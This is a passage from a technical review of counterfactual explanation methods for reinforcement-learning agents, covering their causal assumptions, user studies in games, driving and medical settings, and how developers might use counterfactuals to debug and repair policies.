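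They do not claim that the 176 patients received bad care, and their results could not show this. The same model both picked the alternative treatment and predicted its effect, so overly optimistic predictions would make some alternatives look better than they are. The method also assumes that no hidden factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If a doctor withheld fluids because of a heart problem missing from the data, the program might recommend fluids that the doctor was right to withhold.

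### Other causal models, other answers

The 43% in the treatment example assumes that every patient who improves under A would also improve under B. If instead all 60 patients who would improve under B are among the 70 whom A does not help, the answer is 60/70, or 86%. Records cannot show which assumption is correct, because nobody receives both treatments at the same moment.

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) calculates the whole range of answers instead of choosing one model. To keep the range from becoming too wide, it adds two assumptions, one of which is that seeing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the replay. Under B, 40% of patients fail to improve, so this patient's chance of not improving must be at least 40%. This narrows the range for the chance of improving from 43–86% to 43–60%. The program then picks the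 actions with the best worst case. The paper derives direct formulas for the limits, which made its method 4 to 251 times faster than Gumbel-Max.

The probabilities in the records are also uncertain, because the therapy data contained at most about 1,400 transitions from one session to the next, spread over 55 combinations of severity and theme. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) therefore replaces each probability with a range that reflects how much data there is. It then looks for the fewest changes that would reach a target average reward even in the worst case.

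The number of changes needed depends on the target. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid walks into a fire. Changing one action sends it back towards the start, and it usually avoids the fire but never reaches its goal. With two changes, it reaches the goal in more than 60% of the replays. In their tests, Gumbel-Max often changed fewer actions than the worst case required. On Frozen Lake, the icy grid, its sequences had an average worst-case reward of −4.8, compared with 34.6 for the cautious method. The tests used 100,000 simulated runs, far more data than a therapy trial can provide. With less data, the ranges would be wider, and the cautious method might change more actions than necessary.

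*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes another weakness of Gumbel-Max. As a replay moves further from the original run, that run may stop affecting the predictions. A patient's response to a session while severely depressed may reveal little about how the same patient would have responded with mild symptoms. The program then predicts what would happen to a typical patient while appearing to describe this one. The paper offers a way to keep a replay close enough to the original run that the run still affects the predictions, though this usually lowers the reward.

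### Adjusting a dose

Counting changed actions makes little sense when the action is an insulin dose, because a tiny adjustment would count as much as doubling it. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* measures the difference between two sequences as

$$D=\sum_{j}\frac{|\text{new}_j-\text{old}_j|}{|\text{old}_j|+\delta}$$

where $\text{old}_j$ is the original dose at step $j$, $\text{new}_j$ is the changed dose and $\delta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Leaving $\delta$ aside, raising a dose from 0.02 to 0.03 units costs 0.5, and raising it from 0.10 to 0.11 costs 0.1. Starting insulin when the original dose was zero can be extremely expensive, since the formula then divides by $\delta$ alone. That may be reasonable for a doctor who wants to keep to the original plan, but it discourages the program from pointing out a missed dose.

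The method trains a new policy by reinforcement learning. The policy starts from the same states as the recorded runs and learns to maximize

$$\mathbb E\bigl[G(\tau')-\lambda D\bigr]$$

where $G(\tau')$ is the total reward of the new run and $\lambda$ sets the price of departing from the original actions. One trained policy can then produce alternatives for many runs. A user can also fix what happens in certain states, for example by requiring a dose of 0.03 units whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL. The program treats those states as out of its control and optimizes the rest.

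The researchers tested the method on a diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and on Lunar Lander, a game in which an agent lands a rocket. For each test run, they generated ten alternatives and checked whether at least one earned a higher reward. In Lunar Lander, this happened for 81% of the runs when no state had a required action, but for only 31% when the rocket had to leave its engines off in certain states. In the diabetes task, the new policy balanced reward and change better than the original policy for 67% of runs with one simulated patient and 86% with several. The test sets contained only 18 runs for diabetes and 12 for Lunar Lander.

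The 81% also overstates what changing the actions achieved. Ten new runs of the original policy included at least one that beat the recorded run 61% of the time. Unlike ACTER, the method does not repeat the original chance events, so a better result can come from better luck. This makes the method more convincing for showing what could go better from a given point than for showing what would have prevented the failure.

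### Choosing by what is available

| Method | What it needs | States and actions | Chance events in the replay |
|--|--|--|--|
| ACTER, by Gajcin and Dusparic | A simulator that can repeat a run | Discrete or continuous | The original ones, then many new ones |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | Logged data and one assumed causal model | Few states and actions, all discrete | Drawn to fit the record |
| Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez | Logged data and a causal model that can run backwards | Continuous states, discrete actions | Worked out exactly from the record |
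| Lally and colleagues, 2026 | Logged data, knowledge of which transitions are possible, and looser causal assumptions | Discrete | Every possibility the assumptions allow |
| *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* | A simulator, but no causal model | Continuous actions | New ones |

For a car or a game, a simulator is the better choice. It can repeat the other vehicles' movements, so nobody has to guess how chance events would have affected the outcome of a different action. ACTER also accepts any failure function, while the methods that use logs evaluate a run by its total reward, so a developer would have to express "no collision" as a reward before using them. Simulators have errors, though, and a crash that a lane change prevents in simulation may still happen on a real road.

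Explanations about patients often have to rely on logs. The most defensible use of those logs is to pick out a few cases for experts to review, as Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez propose. To claim that a particular decision caused harm, a hospital would need at least an answer that holds across the plausible causal models, and would still have to rule out unrecorded reasons for the treatment.

Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that a model learned from data could replace ACTER's simulator, but they left this for later work. The models that Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train in *Look Back* could be suitable. They use the record of a run to predict how it would have gone with other actions under the same chance events. Where the surroundings are harder to predict than the effects of an action, these models were easier to learn than ordinary ones, because they can take the surroundings from the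 record. On a highway, for example, such a model would only have to predict what would have changed if the car had moved right, not all of the traffic. Kim and colleagues use the models to train better agents, not to explain failures.

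## Whether counterfactuals help people find an agent's faults

A program can check whether a changed action prevents a crash, but researchers need studies with people to find out whether the explanation helps anyone understand what is wrong with the agent. Few have run such studies, and most participants were members of the public.

### Spotting a defective agent

Olson and colleagues asked 60 people with no expertise in machine learning to distinguish their normal Space Invaders agent from the one that could not see its own ship. They chose this flaw because it was hard to notice. The flawed agent's average score was almost the same as the normal agent's. When they hid half of the screen instead, the agent played only in the visible half, which made the flaw obvious.

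Participants played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. They then said which agent had a malfunction and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Next they studied ten explanations for each agent, each with the original screen, a counterfactual screen and a picture that highlighted the differences. Participants ticked the objects they thought the agent was paying attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of their ticks and answered the first two questions again.

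Half of the participants saw counterfactual screens generated by Olson's method, and the other half saw the most similar real screen in which the agent had acted differently.

| Counterfactual screens | Picked the flawed agent before | Picked the flawed agent after |
|--|--|--|
| Generated | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Nearest real screen | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

The improvement with generated screens was statistically significant, but the decline with real ones was not. After the videos, nobody in the group with generated screens could say what the flaw was. At the end, 60% could, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four objects.

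The chart probably helped, since participants in both groups said it had influenced their decision. But it cannot explain the whole improvement, because the group with real screens also saw a chart and did not improve. A bigger problem is that the researchers used a different setting to generate the flawed agent's counterfactuals, to make the changes easier to see. Participants might have noticed that one agent's pictures changed more than the other's, although this would not have told them which object the agent couldn't see.

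Participants also did not need accurate counterfactuals, because they only had to notice that the flawed agent's ship never moved. In Huber's tests, fewer than one in five of this method's pictures made these agents act as intended. The study is good evidence that people can find a blind spot this way when they know that one of two agents has one.

### Recognising a strategy

Huber and colleagues studied three Pacman agents that had learned different strategies because they were trained with different rewards. One focused on blue ghosts, which are worth many points, another on power pills, and the third on avoiding dangerous ghosts. None of the agents was defective. The researchers analysed the answers of 81 people recruited online. For each agent, participants saw five screens with the agent's action and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They got a point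 if they chose the right object and no wrong one.

People who saw no counterfactuals averaged 0.8 points out of 3. Those who saw counterfactuals from Olson's method averaged 1.18, and those who saw those from Huber's method, GANterfactual-RL, averaged 1.65. The GANterfactual-RL group did significantly better than either of the others.

The comparison may make the counterfactuals look more helpful than they were. Each group started with 30 people, but the researchers excluded seven from the GANterfactual-RL group, two from the group with Olson's method and none from the group without counterfactuals. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactuals, which could not apply to the group that had none. The exclusions may therefore have removed careless participants mainly from the groups with counterfactuals.

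Participants then chose which agent should play for them if they wanted to score points, and which if they wanted to survive. Counterfactuals did not significantly improve these choices. Huber and colleagues point out that people often expect the agent that survives longest to score most, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts. Participants needed to recognise an agent's strategy and also know the game well enough to judge it.

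The counterfactuals also did not make people more satisfied. Satisfaction in the first task, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 3.77 without counterfactuals and 3.20 with those from Olson's method, a significant difference. Some participants in both counterfactual groups complained about visual errors in the pictures.

### Predicting what an agent will do

To test RACCER, which searches for situations the agent can reach, Gajcin and Dusparic trained two agents for the grid with the dragon. One avoided heavily penalized actions and walked around walls, while the other chopped through them to finish quickly. For each agent, participants saw ten situations, each with the agent's action and two counterfactuals showing when it would have chopped or shot instead. They then predicted the agent's action in ten new situations without explanations.

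Among the 121 participants analysed, those who had seen RACCER's counterfactuals predicted 76.2% of the agents' actions correctly, compared with 70.9% for those who had seen GANterfactual-RL's. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about one more correct answer in 20. The study had no group without counterfactuals, so people might have predicted the actions just as well after only seeing what the agents did.

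Participants also had to choose which agent was better at keeping costs low and which was better at finishing quickly. They chose correctly 53.2% of the time with RACCER and 58.6% with GANterfactual-RL, which is not a significant difference. Guessing would give 50%. People could therefore predict many individual actions without understanding the main difference between the agents. They rated RACCER's explanations as more useful, detailed and complete, but not significantly more actionable, even though RACCER looks for situations that the agent can easily reach.

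Some faults appear only in places an agent rarely visits. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) used a second policy to steer an agent to unfamiliar but reachable places in a grid of rooms, then recorded what it did from there. Online participants watched ten of these videos, ten random ones, or ten showing moments when the agent was most certain of its action. They then completed two tasks in which the agent started in a different room. In one, they picked out the agent's real behaviour from three videos, and in the other they predicted whether it would reach its goal. The videos from unfamiliar places improved results in only one task.

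### Correcting a crash

Only the ACTER study isolates the effect of making an explanation actionable. Gajcin and Dusparic ran ACTER on crashes in the highway task and divided 60 people from English-speaking countries into two groups. Both groups learned which earlier action to change, but only the first learned what the car should have done instead. For example, the first group might read that the car should have moved right two steps before the crash, and the second only that the car should have acted differently at that step.

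Every participant studied ten crashes with these explanations. They then saw new crashes without explanations and had to say which action to change and how to prevent the crash. The researchers chose test crashes that only one alternative sequence of actions would have prevented, and they dropped one of the ten test questions because of a display error.

| Result on the nine test crashes | Action and replacement | Action only |
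|--|--|--|
| Identified the action to change | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.03% | 18.5% |

Learning the replacements made no significant difference to either result. On average, both groups identified the action in about four of the nine crashes and corrected fewer than two. Gajcin and Dusparic had expected the fuller explanation to help. With only 60 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit. It also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether both kinds of explanation helped equally or neither helped.

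The test measured whether people could learn from ten solved crashes how to solve another. This is hard because moving right, for example, may have worked in one crash only because the right lane was free. Someone investigating a crash with ACTER, however, would have the explanation for that crash, including the replacement action.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) describes why counterfactual explanations are hard to test fairly. If researchers ask people what would have to change for an agent to act differently, the explanation often contains the answer. Testing people on new cases, as in the ACTER study, avoids this problem but no longer measures how useful an explanation is for the case it describes.

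### More confidence without better answers

The group that learned the replacements rated the explanations as significantly more useful, detailed and actionable. They also said the explanations made them more confident in their understanding of the agent. Ratings of satisfaction, completeness, reliability and trustworthiness did not differ significantly.

Gajcin and Dusparic worry about the higher confidence because people may rely on an agent they do not really understand. Celar and Byrne found a similar gap between ratings and understanding with the alcohol app.

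The evidence for false confidence about agents is still weak. The researchers compared eight ratings, which made it more likely that some would differ by chance. The p-value for confidence was 0.034, but a strict correction for eight comparisons would require a value below about 0.006, which none of the ratings reached. Participants also rated their overall confidence rather than their confidence in each answer. They had learned more about the ten training crashes, so some extra confidence about those was reasonable. A better test would ask people how sure they are of each answer and compare this with how often they are right.

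### Why the results differ

Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that the highway task was too complex for the explanations to help non-experts. In the Space Invaders and Pacman studies, people looked at one screen at a time. A crash in the highway task develops over several steps, so people have to connect an early action with a later result.

The faults also differed. The flawed Space Invaders agent never saw its ship, so all ten of its explanations contained the same clue. The highway agent usually drove well, and its crashes may have had different causes, so what people learned about one crash might not have applied to the next.

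Finding a fault is also easier than correcting it. Olson's participants chose between two agents and then among four objects, whereas a single correction on the highway could replace any of the last five actions with one of four alternatives, giving 20 options. A person could see that the car had reacted too late and still not know whether it should have braked or changed lanes.

Taking the explanations away probably made the ACTER test harder. Huber's participants could look at the counterfactuals while they answered, and Olson's had the chart of their earlier judgements. But this cannot fully explain ACTER's result, because RACCER's participants also answered without explanations and did slightly better than their comparison group. RACCER's participants had to predict what an agent would do, and had just seen ten examples of its behaviour. ACTER's participants had to work out what the agent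 *should* have done, which they could not learn by watching it crash.

The ACTER study made the narrowest comparison. Both groups learned which action to change, so any difference between them had to come from the replacement action alone. Huber compared people who saw counterfactuals with people who saw none, which allowed for a larger effect.

### People who build agents

The studies of lay participants are most relevant to end-users who want to check an agent before relying on it, which is the use Olson and colleagues had in mind. They do not show whether counterfactuals help developers, who can also read the code, inspect the rewards and rerun the agent. This access could make counterfactuals more useful, because developers can test what the counterfactuals suggest, or less useful, because developers might have found the fault anyway. The test environments were also much simpler than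 most real systems.

At least one study included professional developers. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) presents LangXRL, a system that explains an agent's behaviour in ordinary language. Seven of the study's 14 participants developed reinforcement-learning models: four engineers, a professor and two graduate students. The other seven used models that these developers had built. The tasks involved a self-driving car and battles in the video game StarCraft II.

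Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* that LangXRL's users could edit information about the agent's history and see how its behaviour changed. This helped them identify abnormal behaviour more than fixed text did, although they often did not know what to edit first. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only seven developers, and the system's wording may have helped as well as the counterfactual edits.

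In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) recruited 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning, as stand-ins for developers. A simulated car drove normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash. The students watched two clips, guessed what triggered the change, and then checked their guesses with one of two tools. Eight used ASQ-IT, which finds clips that match a request, such as "starts in lane 2, above a car". The other five watched clips that a program had picked as important.

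Half of the ASQ-IT users identified the exact trigger in their final answers, compared with one of the five others. On a scale from 0 to 3, the ASQ-IT group's average score rose from 1.0 for the first guesses to 1.88 for the final answers, while the other group's fell from 2.0 to 1.4. With so few people, chance could explain the difference. The scoring also changed, because students could list several guesses at first but had to give only one at the end.

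How the students used the tool is more informative. One searched ASQ-IT for clips with the car above another car in lane 2, then in other lanes, to find out whether the lane mattered. Six of the eight students changed their guesses after such checks, and four of those six improved their score. Six also adjusted their confidence in a way that Amitai and colleagues considered justified, four of them by lowering it. One of the others became more confident in an answer that was only partly right.

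ASQ-IT finds recordings of what the agent did but does not generate counterfactuals. Its users could look for evidence against their own ideas, which ACTER's participants could not do. A counterfactual tool that let people choose what to change might also keep them from becoming overconfident, but this study did not test one.

### Debugging time and the quality of repairs

None of these studies measured how long a developer took to repair a policy, or how well the policy worked afterwards. Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring time in debugging studies, but they mean the time people take to answer a question, which they call easy to measure but very noisy. Their other measures are how well people can predict an agent's actions or goals, or say what would change its action. A developer could do all of this well and still not know how to fix the training code.

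Researchers have studied repair with other kinds of explanation. According to Rachum and colleagues, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi had non-experts repair a Super Mario Bros agent step by step with interactive explanations in 2021. But Rachum and colleagues know of no benchmark that compares explanation methods for agents by the repairs they lead to, and they propose one called EvalXRL. It would introduce a known fault into an agent, give a developer one explanation method and score the repaired agent:

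$$\text{score}=\frac{P_{\text{post}}-P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{broken}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{broken}}$ is the faulty agent's performance, $P_{\text{post}}$ is its performance after the repair, and $P_{\text{clean}}$ is the performance of an agent without the fault. The main score always lies between 0 and 1. If the faulty agent earns 20 points, the repaired one 80 and the fault-free one 100, the score is 0.75. To measure the explanations' contribution, the benchmark subtracts the score of a developer who had only the code and the agent. If that developer scored 0.70, the explanations added 0.05.

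Counterfactual analysis is among the first methods that Rachum and colleagues plan to test. Their planned faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high in a data-centre cooling system, and an agent that values future rewards too little and settles for small treasures nearby. The researchers expect some explanations to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom unrelated to the cause.

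In August 2026, EvalXRL was still a design without results. It would use an AI coding agent as the "developer" because tests with people are slow and expensive. Rachum and colleagues think the results would be useful in themselves if coding agents take over more debugging, but warn that an explanation that helps a coding agent may not help a person. They suggest checking this with about 12 people who have software engineering experience. This check would test how well people understand the explanations, but not how well they can fix the faulty agent.

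## How a developer debugs a policy with counterfactuals

The counterfactual "move right two steps before the crash" corrects a single run. To repair the policy, a developer also has to find out what in the training led the agent to stay in its lane. The procedure below combines steps from several papers, none of which tests the whole procedure.

1. *Define the failure.* The developer writes a failure function that marks collisions and anything else that should count. If it marks only collisions, a car that never moves passes.
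2. *Collect failed runs.* For each one, the developer saves the simulator's full state at several points before the failure. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AeroRSI*, a method for drones that follow written instructions, space these points exponentially. The nearest ones catch the last bad action and the furthest ones catch an earlier wrong turn.
3. *Find small changes that avoid the failure.* ACTER can search for them. After each change, the agent should carry on under its own policy, because a rescue that only a better driver could complete is of little use. Wu and colleagues accept a replacement action only if the original action fails again or does clearly worse, and the replacement works a second time.
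4. *Group the changes.* The developer sorts them by the original action, the replacement, the time before the crash and the traffic. If braking instead of accelerating behind a close car would have prevented 60 of 100 crashes, that is a pattern. A change that helped once may reflect bad luck.
5. *Form a hypothesis about the fault.* Lists of known faults help here. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) classifies faults found in 761 Stack Overflow posts and GitHub issues. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) links symptoms to root causes for eight components of a reinforcement-learning program.
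6. *Change one thing in training.* The developer retrains several times with the change and several times without it, since training is partly random and a single pair of agents could differ by chance.
7. *Retest on new runs.* These should include situations that the old policy handled well.

The last step needs many runs. When Wu and colleagues tested the same drone policy twice, about a quarter of the routes ended differently and the overall success rate changed by up to two percentage points. A one-point gain after a repair may therefore not come from the repair.

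AeroRSI automates most of this loop, but it trains the policy on better actions without forming a hypothesis about why the policy chose worse ones.

### Hesitation or false confidence?

Gajcin and Dusparic's tests of ACTER include a small example of diagnosis. They compared ACTER with five simpler methods. Each picks one past decision by a fixed rule, tries random replacements for it, and keeps those that avoid the failure. The rules use different criteria, so their success rates may indicate where the agent goes wrong.

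| Decision the method changes | Highway crashes avoided | Plant deaths avoided | Steps before the crash, on average |
|--|--|--|--|
| Where the agent was uncertain | 53% | 0% | 3.8 |
| Where the agent was certain | 15% | 90% | 1.4 |
| Where the best and worst actions differed most in expected reward | 23% | 92% | 2.7 |
| Where the agent's situation looked best | 44% | 21% | 4.7 |
| Where the reward was at a low point | 20% | 0% | 1.8 |

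The last column covers only successful highway changes. It is an estimate based on the published recency scores, and assumes that the program weighted each change by its distance from the crash, as those scores suggest.

Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that the car crashed because of actions it was unsure about, and that the farming agent was falsely confident. Other explanations fit the same numbers, but a developer who accepted this one would train the car more in the situations where it was unsure, and would look for what caused the farming agent to learn the wrong behavior.

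One is timing, because a car four steps from a crash has more ways to avoid it than a car one step away, however confident the agent is. Successful changes to uncertain decisions came almost four steps before the crash, while successful changes to certain decisions came little more than one step before. The two rules with the earliest changes also avoided the most crashes, and the rule with the latest changes avoided the fewest. To separate the effect of timing from that of confidence, a developer could compare certain and uncertain decisions made the same number of steps before a crash.

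Another problem is the measure of certainty, the entropy of the agent's Q-values (its estimates of future reward for each action). Entropy is high when the estimates are nearly equal, which can happen because the agent has not learned which action is best or because the choice makes no difference. If four litres of water are as good as five, the farming agent counts as uncertain, but changing that decision will not save the plant. This could explain the 0%. It would also explain why the rule based on the largest difference between actions did about as well on the farm as the rule based on certainty, since both pick moments when the choice matters.

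The farm agent may have been falsely confident, since it clearly preferred one action when another would have saved the plant. But it may also have estimated the reward correctly. Gajcin and Dusparic describe rewards for reaching each growth stage and for harvesting a ripe plant, and mention no penalty for a dead one. If there is none, continuing to water a plant that might die could be worth the risk.

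The same can happen on the highway. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, describe a training run in a version of the highway task with this reward at each step:

$$r_t=-1\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{collision}]+0.4\,\tilde v_t+0.1\,\tilde\ell_t$$

Here $\tilde v_t$ rises from 0 at 20 metres per second to 1 at 30, and $\tilde\ell_t$ rises from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost. The agent first learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 4% to 85% over four million steps. It then learned to drive faster and crashed more often because the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties, so more training would not fix the problem.

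A developer can test the hesitation explanation by training the policy further. If the explanation is right, the car should become more certain at these moments and crash less. If it becomes more certain but crashes just as often, hesitation was not the cause. The developer should also try all four alternative actions at each step instead of random ones, because random choices could miss an action that prevents the crash and make the original decision look harmless.

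### One bad action, several possible causes

Even a reliable correction leaves the cause open. The planned benchmark EvalXRL includes a small grid with large treasures worth 10 points and small ones worth 1. Rachum and colleagues list several faults that would make an agent settle for the small treasures:

- The training program clips rewards, so that a large treasure counts no more than a small one.
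- The discount factor is 0.3 instead of 0.99. A large treasure two steps further away than a small one is then worth $10\times0.3^2=0.9$, which is less than 1.
- Someone has set the reward for a large treasure to 1.5 instead of 10.

In each case, a counterfactual sequence would have the agent walk on to the large treasure. But the repairs differ, and raising the discount factor does not help an agent whose rewards are clipped.

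The developer can separate the first two causes with a second counterfactual that puts a large and a small treasure at the same distance from the agent. An agent that discounts too heavily should take the large one, because the discount reduces both by the same factor. An agent trained on clipped rewards has no reason to prefer either.

### Checking the reward

A developer who has a failed run and a corrected one can compare the rewards they earn. If the failed run earns more, the policy may be doing what its training encouraged. If the corrected run earns more, the agent had an incentive to avoid the failure, so the fault probably lies in what it could observe, where it trained or how it learned.

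The developer has to compare the original and corrected runs over enough steps. Under the highway reward above, a car that drives at full speed for five steps and crashes on the fifth earns $5\times0.4-1=1$, leaving out the lane bonus. In the corrected run, it brakes to 20 metres per second for all five steps and earns 0, so crashing seems better. But if the corrected car then drives at full speed for three more steps, it earns 1.2, which is more than the crashed car earned.

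Sometimes nobody wrote the reward down. In reward learning, a program infers it from people's demonstrations or judgements, and may infer it wrongly. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, explain such a reward with pairs of short paths:

$$\{(t_{\text{org}},\bar r_{\text{org}}),\ (t_{\text{cf}},\bar r_{\text{cf}})\}$$

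The original path $t_{\text{org}}$ and the counterfactual path $t_{\text{cf}}$ start in the same state but follow different actions, and each comes with its average reward, $\bar r$. In the paper's example, a car that drives straight gets 4 and a car that swerves gets 2, which suggests that the learned reward penalizes swerving or coming close to the other lane.

The program chooses pairs by a weighted sum of six criteria: a large difference in reward, similar paths, variety across pairs, a starting point where the agent strongly prefers some actions, a counterfactual that earns a high reward, and short paths. One search method uses a tree, much as RACCER does. A faster one makes the agent deviate a few times and then lets the policy continue.

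Wehner and colleagues tested this in a grid representing a burning building, where the agent has to rescue seven people and reduce the fire. They trained a neural network on 800 pairs to predict the learned reward for new paths. The tree search produced the most informative pairs but took about 15 seconds for each, compared with 5 seconds for the faster method. Random pairs were much less informative. But the correlation between the network's predictions and the true values was at most 0.60 with any method.

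The experiment used a network in place of a human reader, so the result does not show that people would learn anything from the pairs. It also covered only one learned reward in one environment. The paths from the tree search averaged fewer than three steps, which further limits their use for debugging. As the braking car example shows, a sensible sacrifice can look like a loss when only a few steps are shown. The pairs are therefore better for seeing what a reward favours from moment to moment than whether it favours a whole failed run.

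### The smallest change to the policy

If the fault affects many decisions, a developer may want to change the policy itself and see what comes out differently. COUNTERPOL, from Deshmukh, R. and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, looks for a policy that reaches a chosen level of performance while staying close to the original:

$$\pi_{\text{cf}}=\arg\min_{\pi}\ |J_\pi-R_{\text{target}}|+k\cdot D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$$

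Here $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $J_\pi$ is the average return of the new one and $R_{\text{target}}$ is the return the developer asks for. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the action probabilities have changed, and $k$ sets how heavily changes are penalized. Suppose a car accelerates with probability 0.9 and brakes with probability 0.1. Changing these to 0.8 and 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.04, and changing them to 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.23. The program averages the divergence over the states it visits.

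The target return can be higher or lower than the current one. One Lunar Lander agent had an average return of about 50, and tended to start slowly, drop quickly halfway down and land near the right-hand flag. With a target of 100, the new policy descended evenly and landed further left, between the flags. With a target of 150, it also slowed down before landing. With a target of 0, it started fast, fell freely and landed outside the flags. A walking robot that knelt on its right leg walked upright and faster with a higher target, and knelt more with a lower one. A developer could infer that kneeling lowers the return.

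Deshmukh and colleagues ran the search on three simple control tasks, with three versions of the agent per task and three target returns per version. The average return ended close to the target in all 27 combinations.

It is less clear that the changes are the smallest possible. The penalty would often keep the policy too close to the original to reach the target, so after every few updates the program replaces $\pi_0$ with the current policy and then penalizes only the distance from that newer policy. In one case, lowering the return on a pole-balancing task from 368 to 250 took 1,340 replacements on average. After that many, little in the formula keeps the result close to the policy the developer wanted to understand.

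Rachum and colleagues add in *BXRL* that several policies may be equally close to the original, so two searches can give different explanations. The developer also has to tune $k$ for each task, then compare two complete policies to work out which differences matter. Deshmukh and colleagues made this comparison by looking at recordings, but did not test whether others would draw the same conclusions.

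Deshmukh and colleagues prove that when the target is the highest possible return, their search is equivalent to trust-region optimization, a standard way of training agents. The counterfactual policy is then what further training would aim for. This limits its use for debugging, because it shows what a better agent does but not why the first training run did not produce one. A higher return also does not guarantee fewer crashes, since a car can earn more by driving faster.

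*BXRL* proposes a version that would aim at the failure directly. The developer replaces the return with a *behaviour measure*, a number for how strongly a policy shows some habit. For crashes, the paper uses six highway situations, two each in which moving left, moving right or accelerating led to a collision two steps later:

$$m_c(\pi)=\tfrac13\Bigl(\mathbb E_{o\sim D_L}[\pi(\text{left}\mid o)]+\mathbb E_{o\sim D_R}[\pi(\text{right}\mid o)]+\mathbb E_{o\sim D_F}[\pi(\text{faster}\mid o)]\Bigr)$$

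Each term is the average probability of the harmful action in its two situations. The search would look for the smallest change that lowers $m_c$ from, say, 0.7 to 0.1, and might find that the car has to brake more when another vehicle is close ahead. The search would need no new driving, because the measure depends only on the policy's probabilities. Nobody has yet built this version, and a policy that scores well on the six situations could still crash in one that the measure doesn't cover.

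### Asking for an alternative in words

To test a hypothesis, a developer often has to simulate an alternative that no search has suggested. TalkToAgent, by Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), lets a developer or plant engineer request such a simulation in ordinary language. It uses five language-model agents. A coordinator chooses a tool for the question, a coder writes any code needed, an evaluator checks the code, a debugger helps correct it and an explainer describes the result.

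The system simulates three kinds of alternative. The user can set an action for a period of time, for example by fixing a pump at 2.5 volts. The user can ask for a different style, such as more cautious behaviour. Or the user can replace the policy for a while with a simple rule, such as a controller that only switches between two settings. For changes of style, the program adjusts the agent's actions with

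$$a_t^{\text{new}}=a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}+\alpha\,\bigl(a_t^{\text{old}}-a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}\bigr)$$

where $\alpha$ below 1 makes the behaviour more gradual and $\alpha$ above 1 makes it more abrupt. If a pump is at 2 volts and the agent switches it to 4, an $\alpha$ of 0.3 gives 2.6 volts at the first step and about 3 at the second.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on a simulated plant with four connected water tanks and two pumps. They wrote 90 questions, 50 of which asked for counterfactuals. GPT-4.1 matched 97.5% of all the questions to the right type of tool when its instructions included a few examples, and 96.6% when they didn't. The smallest model they tried matched 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. For rule-based alternatives, the system also had to write working code. It sometimes failed within ten attempts, though less often with the debugger.

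These percentages measure whether the system understood the request, not whether its explanation was correct or would help anyone find a fault. The researchers judged the explanations themselves, on a single plant.

In one of the researchers' examples, a counterfactual question keeps a developer from making a bad repair. After the target changed, the water in one tank first moved the wrong way, which looked like a mistake by the agent. The researchers asked what would have happened if the agent had done the opposite. The first tank would have improved, but the same problem would have grown worse in another tank and overall control would have suffered, so the agent's action was a reasonable compromise between connected tanks.

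TalkToAgent simulates the alternative that the user describes. It does not search for alternatives that avoid a failure, though Kim and colleagues suggest working backwards from a desired outcome as a next step. For now, a developer would need something like ACTER to find such alternatives and could then use TalkToAgent to explore them.

### Why patching one run can cause new failures

The quickest repair is to train the policy on the corrected run. *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) warns that this run still contains the mistakes that led to the failure, so a policy that imitates all of it learns them along with the correction. Its method trains only on the successful corrective actions.

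Training on corrections alone causes a different problem. In AeroRSI, many corrections are turns, because a drone about to hit something has to turn. Wu and colleagues explain that a policy trained only on these starts to turn too often elsewhere. They therefore mix in states from successful flights and treat the current policy's own action as correct, so the policy keeps its behaviour where nothing is wrong.

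With this precaution, three rounds of repair raised the success rate on test routes from 46.4% to 67.5% and halved the number of collisions. It took several rounds because a flight ends at its first failure. A drone that no longer hits the first building may go on to hit a second. The repair only revealed this second crash, but because the crash is new in the records, a developer might mistake it for a side effect and undo a good repair.

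Other new failures really are side effects. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, give the example of a care robot that reaches a patient in time from every room except the kitchen. Retraining it for the kitchen may spoil its route from the living room, because the same network controls both. They therefore look for a new controller $\pi'$ that succeeds from as many of the failed starting points as possible, under the condition

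$$S^{\text{success}}_{\pi}\subseteq S^{\text{success}}_{\pi'}$$

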